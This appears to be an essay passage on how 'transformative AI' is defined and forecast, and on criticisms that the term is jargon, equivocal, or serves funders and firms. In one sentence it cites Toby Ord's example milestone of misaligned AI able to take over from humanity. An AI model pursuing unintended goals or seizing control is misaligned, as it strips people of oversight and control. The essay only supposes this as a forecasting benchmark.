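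The same three economists have used more than one definition. Their 2024 draft surveyed several, including growth of at least 30% a year, and suggested that a collection of indicators would be more useful than a single sharp boundary. In their later introduction to a volume of conference papers, Agrawal and colleagues describe the AI they have in mind as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They explain it as millions of systems that match the brightest people in virtually all cognitive domains and work 10 to 100 times as fast. This description is based on capabilities and doesn't mention growth. It suited the conference, where they asked participants to assume that such AI existed and work out the consequences, but a forecaster using it would arrive at a different date than one using a growth threshold.

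Other definitions are even stricter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) both require machines that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, though the first concedes that the exact definition may be "somewhat fuzzy". Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by contrast, applies the term to modest, substantial and extreme changes. Even in its extreme scenario, GDP is only 32% higher by 2030, an increase that growth at Cotra's rate would nearly achieve in a single year.

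### Whether a sharper milestone would help

The philosopher Toby Ord has defended using vague terms in forecasting. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain whose peak rises above it. Hikers looking up from below can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud and take photographs above it, even though they won't be able to say exactly where it begins when they get there. Ord thinks the concept of AGI is similarly useful while AGI is far off, and much less useful once it is close.

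For his own forecast, he chose AI capable enough to change civilization. His examples were AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers didn't intend), AI that had made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that had doubled the global rate of technological progress. A commenter objected that these milestones differ greatly and that each is vague in its own way. People could argue for years about whether AI was able to take over, and it is unclear how anyone would tell the permanently unemployable from the merely unemployed.

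Ord agreed, but said he knew of no precise definition that would help him estimate how long people have to influence how AI turns out. He considered asking when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs. A forecaster would then have to work out how that date related to the point when it becomes too late to act. The forecaster might also spend a lot of effort on the last 1% of jobs, which have little to do with that deadline and which people might reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

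So a sharper milestone moves some of the uncertainty instead of removing it, but that is still useful. If one forecaster expects AI to replace remote workers by 2032 and thinks the deadline comes two years earlier, others can check the first claim and argue separately about the second. With a single vague date, they can't tell which part was wrong. Forecasters can also reduce the problem of the last 1% fairly easily by choosing 90% instead, or by forecasting several milestones. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* suggests considering specific capabilities, specific impacts or the conditions for a catastrophe, though it says it has no settled answer.

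Vagueness matters more for precise forecasts. Ord gave a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. A five-year disagreement about when AI had crossed his threshold would hardly affect a forecast that wide, but it would ruin one that put the event between 2028 and 2031.

Clear wording doesn't guarantee consistent answers, either. In a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017, some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others estimated the same for every occupation. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the dates should have been close. The median answers were about 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations.

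### The definitions applied to late 2026

The state of AI at the end of 2026 is hard to classify because different kinds of evidence conflict. Ord mentions a February article in *Nature* that argued that the best existing AI already counts as AGI. He sets the bar higher but agrees that the question is debatable. In August, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that a revised study had found no widespread displacement of workers, although an employment gap associated with AI had widened to 19% for young workers. In September, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* called the economic effects of AI disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing.

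| Definition | What it requires | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's rough definition | AI that sets off a transition like the industrial revolution | No visible transition, but one may have begun |
| Karnofsky's jobs description | Ability to do most jobs of 2016, or work worth over half of wages, at human cost | Probably not; employment figures can't settle it |
| 2019 survey | AI has replaced humans in half of useful work | No |
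| Cotra's growth definition | Software that would make growth ten times as fast if used wherever profitable | Unproven, because nobody has used it that widely |
| Economists' 2025 threshold | Productivity growth 3 to 5 times the average | No sign of it |
| "Country of geniuses" | Millions of very fast systems matching the brightest people | Disputed |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level | Potential for broad, practically irreversible change | Plausibly yes |

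The employment findings show that AI hasn't met the survey definition, since it can't have replaced humans in half of all work without widespread displacement. They are much weaker evidence that AI hasn't met Karnofsky's jobs description, because firms may be slow to use an ability that already exists. A better argument is that many of the world's jobs in 2016 were in farming, construction and other physical work, which software can't do without capable robots. It is harder to rule out that AI has met the wage condition, since office work makes up a larger share of the world's pay than of its jobs.

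Evidence of ability has the opposite limitation. An AI system's proof of a famous theorem counts towards a country of geniuses because it shows great mathematical ability, but it doesn't count towards the economists' threshold until productivity rises. Tests that give AI systems real freelance projects come closer to the jobs description, because they measure paid work.

Many economists treat the transformation as something still to prepare for. In a July statement released through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), sixteen Nobel laureates, along with other economists and AI researchers, warned that increasingly capable AI could reshape the economy at unprecedented speed. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded the same month, Ord says transformative AI is likely a decade away. Someone using Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level could say it is already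 here while agreeing with Ord on all the facts.

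## Whether the term is insiders' language that inflates claims

Forecasters have a problem if two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether transformative AI exists. Critics of AI hype suspect that this vagueness also benefits some people who use the term. Their three charges are that a small group uses the term among themselves, that its ambiguity makes claims sound bigger than they are, and that it helps people who profit from large expectations. These charges partly conflict, because a term that few outsiders know can't do much to mislead the public.

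### A small circle of users

In the Institute for Law & AI's review of terms for advanced AI, Matthijs Maas wrote that one drawback of impact-based terms is that they are "more obscure and jargon-heavy". Convergence Analysis, a research group that plans for different AI futures, reports Maas's finding that Open Philanthropy and Epoch, which studies trends in AI, favoured the term "transformative AI" in their reports.

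The term has spread since Maas's 2023 review. Economists have used it in the titles of papers and a conference volume, and Anthropic has published scenarios for transformative AI. Most people who use the term are still specialists, which could matter in court. Maas warns that judges in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning and may not understand "transformative AI" as experts do. In ordinary English, the term could cover software that reorganized a hospital's appointments.

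The term's origin strengthens this criticism. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that his view of when transformative AI might arrive was based on "a large number of undocumented conversations". The technical advisers he spoke to most were close friends he had met through the charity evaluator GiveWell and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, were all early in their careers. They and three other young researchers listed the main unsolved problems in AI, and their combined views suggested at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky also tested his conclusions with other researchers in confidence. He thought outsiders could reach his view of these problems only by becoming experts or by building similar relationships of trust with experts.

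Karnofsky disclosed all this himself, and said that his friends were not a representative sample, that relying on them carried risks, and that he did not expect the post to convince people. The conversations are still hard to check, but he used them to support his forecast, not his definition. A reader can consider whether an imagined future would match the industrial revolution without knowing what Amodei thought in 2016. Reliance on insiders is therefore a fair criticism of the 10% estimate but a weak criticism of the concept.

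### How a modest claim can become a large one

"Transformative" has an ordinary sense as well as Karnofsky's technical one, which makes a bad argument possible:

1. AI is transforming business and daily life, as electricity once did.
2. So AI is transformative.
3. Transformative AI changes civilization as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
4. So AI is changing civilization that much, and deserves money and attention to match.

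Many people would accept step 1, and step 3 is roughly Karnofsky's definition. The conclusion doesn't follow, because "transformative" has its ordinary sense in step 2 and its technical sense in step 3. A speaker who switches between the two senses can win agreement to a modest claim and then treat it as agreement to a huge one.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected examples of the ordinary sense from 2018. The consulting firm Deloitte published a report on how AI was transforming finance, and the research organisation Brookings published one called *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming the World*. The White House said that AI was "quickly transforming American life and American business". All three used the present tense, four years before ChatGPT. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that such effects fell far short of Karnofsky's comparison.

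These examples show that the ordinary sense was common, but not that anyone used it to win agreement to the stronger one. People can make enormous claims without the term. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also quote Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who called AI "more profound than fire or electricity".

A closer case is the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report written mainly for European policymakers. It lists definitions of transformative impact that range from a small reorganization of industries to a new industrial revolution. Because these definitions were so unclear, the report adopts a broad one, "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Its summary then says that transformative impacts could emerge "within years rather than decades". A minister who reads only the summary can't tell how large a change to expect. The report isn't deceptive, since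 it states its definition openly and "radical" implies a large change. But it also suggests that a plausible case for transformative change could justify the resources AI receives, and readers can't judge that without knowing how large the change would be.

Even people who take the strong sense of the term seriously can lower its threshold. Convergence Analysis calls the term "well-defined", quotes several different definitions and then adds its own: AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". The group says it used the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks, but its definition doesn't mention them and sets a threshold for change that electricity would also meet.

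Loose use of the term can make a claim sound smaller as well as bigger. Muehlhauser complained in 2019 that most people underestimated the change Open Philanthropy had in mind. Somebody who has read for years that AI is transforming banking may think a 10% chance of transformative AI refers to similar changes.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) includes a table of plain substitutes for hype-laden terms, for researchers to use with journalists and officials. The table suggests a way to test whether a term does more to inflate a claim or to understate it. An "agent", for example, becomes a model running in a loop with memory, tools and a policy for choosing tasks, which sounds less impressive. But if "transformative AI" becomes "AI that changes the world as much as farming or factories did", the claim sounds more extravagant. By this test, the term understates what its inventor meant.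 The longer phrase would prevent readers from taking the claim as either bigger or smaller than intended.

### Who gains from large expectations

The charge about interests comes mainly from critics who were writing about AGI and similar terms, not transformative AI. Only some of their points apply to transformative AI.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". It said that companies' constant claims that AGI was close sustained investment, and that the goal was so abstract and absolute that it took priority over everything else. One of its examples was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concern about AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people were not set up to coordinate on climate change and that AGI had the best chance of solving it.

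Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, called AGI a "vague signifier" that helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. They thought that people mostly define AGI in ways that suit themselves. For instance, a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender also said that promises of AGI had helped motivate a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives had passed in a funding bill.

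The term "transformative AI" is less useful than "AGI" for selling a product. A company can announce that it has built AGI, as OpenAI more or less did in 2026, but transformative AI refers to an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, which a company can't sell. Open Philanthropy, which also used the term, was a funder with no AI to sell. Still, a funder has to defend its priorities, and Karnofsky wrote that he couldn't rank AI as highly as he planned to without his forecast. Anthropic, which sells AI, now uses the term too.

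Schmidt's argument, by contrast, works just as well with transformative AI. If AI might bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution, almost any present harm, such as pollution or lost jobs, looks small in comparison. An impact-based definition makes this argument easier to make because it specifies the size of the change but not how it will happen. AI Now complained of the same gap, arguing that earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem, whereas promoters of AGI only assert that it will overhaul everything.

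Karnofsky had guarded against part of this danger. He had criticized "Pascal's mugging", an argument that a big enough payoff justifies action however unlikely it is. In 2016 he wrote that being unable to prove a probability very low was no reason to call it high. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support his 10% estimate, and highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more. He gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years. These numbers could be wrong, but they let people weigh the possible benefit against a cost. People can't do that with Schmidt's remark, or when someone repeats the term without the probability.

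Another complaint is that such labels make different things look like one thing. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the phrase "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 funding proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues, who needed a name that would tie together their varied projects and appeal to a funder. Bender argues that putting chess programs, translation software and protein research under one label creates the illusion of a single technology that can learn anything.

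The term "transformative AI" covers an even wider mixture, from automated research to weapons. Karnofsky made it broad on purpose and said so, which makes it less likely to be mistaken for a single machine. But people still ask when transformative AI will "arrive", as if it were one.

Sinha (2026) wrote *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* after President Trump told the United Nations that he now preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and that whoever won it would win. Sinha argues that such language distorts people's understanding and misdirects the law. Much of the article is about words that compare software to minds, such as "hallucination" for a false statement by a chatbot. This criticism largely does not apply to the term "transformative AI", which Karnofsky defined to avoid questions about minds.

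His wording, "AI that precipitates a transition", has a different problem, however. It presents the technology as the actor and leaves out the firms that replace their staff and the governments that let them. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) finds a similar problem in protests against AI, where critics who attack "AI" as if it were a single autonomous force strengthen the image that technology leaders use to exaggerate their products. People who use "transformative AI" to warn of a catastrophe could have the same effect, even if they earn nothing from it.

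A speaker's interest does not make a claim false, though. A surgeon who is paid for each operation may be right that a patient needs one, and the sensible response is to get a second opinion. Accusations of self-interest also come from every side. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accused some people who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would protect their companies from competition. Rejecting claims because of the speaker's motives would therefore mean rejecting warnings about AI as well as promises about it.

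### Assumptions about history

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society depends more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. If they are right, a second opinion from another AI researcher may not settle it. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who think AI could soon match human intelligence and profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. The two sides disagree about whether intelligence has to be biological, how much of the past a forecaster should study, and whether innovation will outpace the bottlenecks that slow it down. Fisher and Severini don't think science can prove an answer to any of these questions.

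Their examples include forecasts that were too high and too low. In the 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that technological progress would be rising towards infinity by 2025. A century later the forecaster Theodore Modis, a skeptic, fitted a curve that levels off to the growth of internet use and expected it to stop at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising. Adams and Modis each trusted a curve, and they could not have worked out which curve to choose by learning more about mining or computer networks.

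Karnofsky's argument in 2016 relied on a similar assumption. He wrote that the agricultural and industrial revolutions had each sped up innovation and growth, and so had arguably made another such transition more likely. This generalizes about history from two cases, and his three friends could not confirm it from their knowledge of machine learning.

People can use the industrial revolution to measure how large a change transformative AI would bring without thinking that history produces such changes regularly. Similarly, an engineer can ask whether a bridge would survive a flood as large as the worst on record without believing that another one is due.

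Fisher and Severini also separate strong transformationalists, who consider the change inevitable, from weak ones, who consider it likely or possible. They think the strong view requires something close to faith but the weak view can be defended, and they note that skeptics depend on unproven assumptions too. Karnofsky's post fits the weak view, since he said the only defensible position on timing was "one of very high uncertainty".

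Fisher and Severini worry that belief in AGI can help bring it about, because companies and governments that consider it inevitable will race to build it first. A hedged forecast gives them less reason to race, but perhaps not much less, since even a 10% chance of dominating a new industrial revolution could attract a lot of money. Fisher and Severini also want far more political theorists and philosophers of history, science and technology to join the debate. Defining AI by its effect on society gives these scholars a clearer role than defining it by what a machine can do.

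### A word that opponents share

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology". A general-purpose technology is one that becomes widely used for many purposes and has effects across the economy. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than AI's abilities will. They reject both the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the view that existing institutions should stay as they are. For example, AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how to make the trials quicker.

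Defenders of Karnofsky's term could cite Kapoor and Narayanan as support. The two argued that AGI is not a milestone, yet they call AI transformative without relying on superintelligence. Karnofsky wanted a term that could be used this way.

But Narayanan and Kapoor may not mean the same thing by "transformative" as Karnofsky did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they described electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal". If they still use "transformative" that way, calling AI transformative commits them to a change like electrification, which is smaller than the one in Karnofsky's definition. Their 2026 article does call for "dramatic institutional change", which could mean something larger. Their emphasis on slow adoption is also compatible with a change on Karnofsky's scale, since the industrial revolution was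 slow too.

The article therefore supports the idea behind the term, that AI can matter enormously without superintelligence, but it also shows how little the word "transformative" means by itself. Kapoor and colleagues would call AI transformative, and so would a chief executive who expects superintelligence to compress a century of progress into a few years. They would probably disagree about whether AI will change civilization as much as industrialization did, and how soon.
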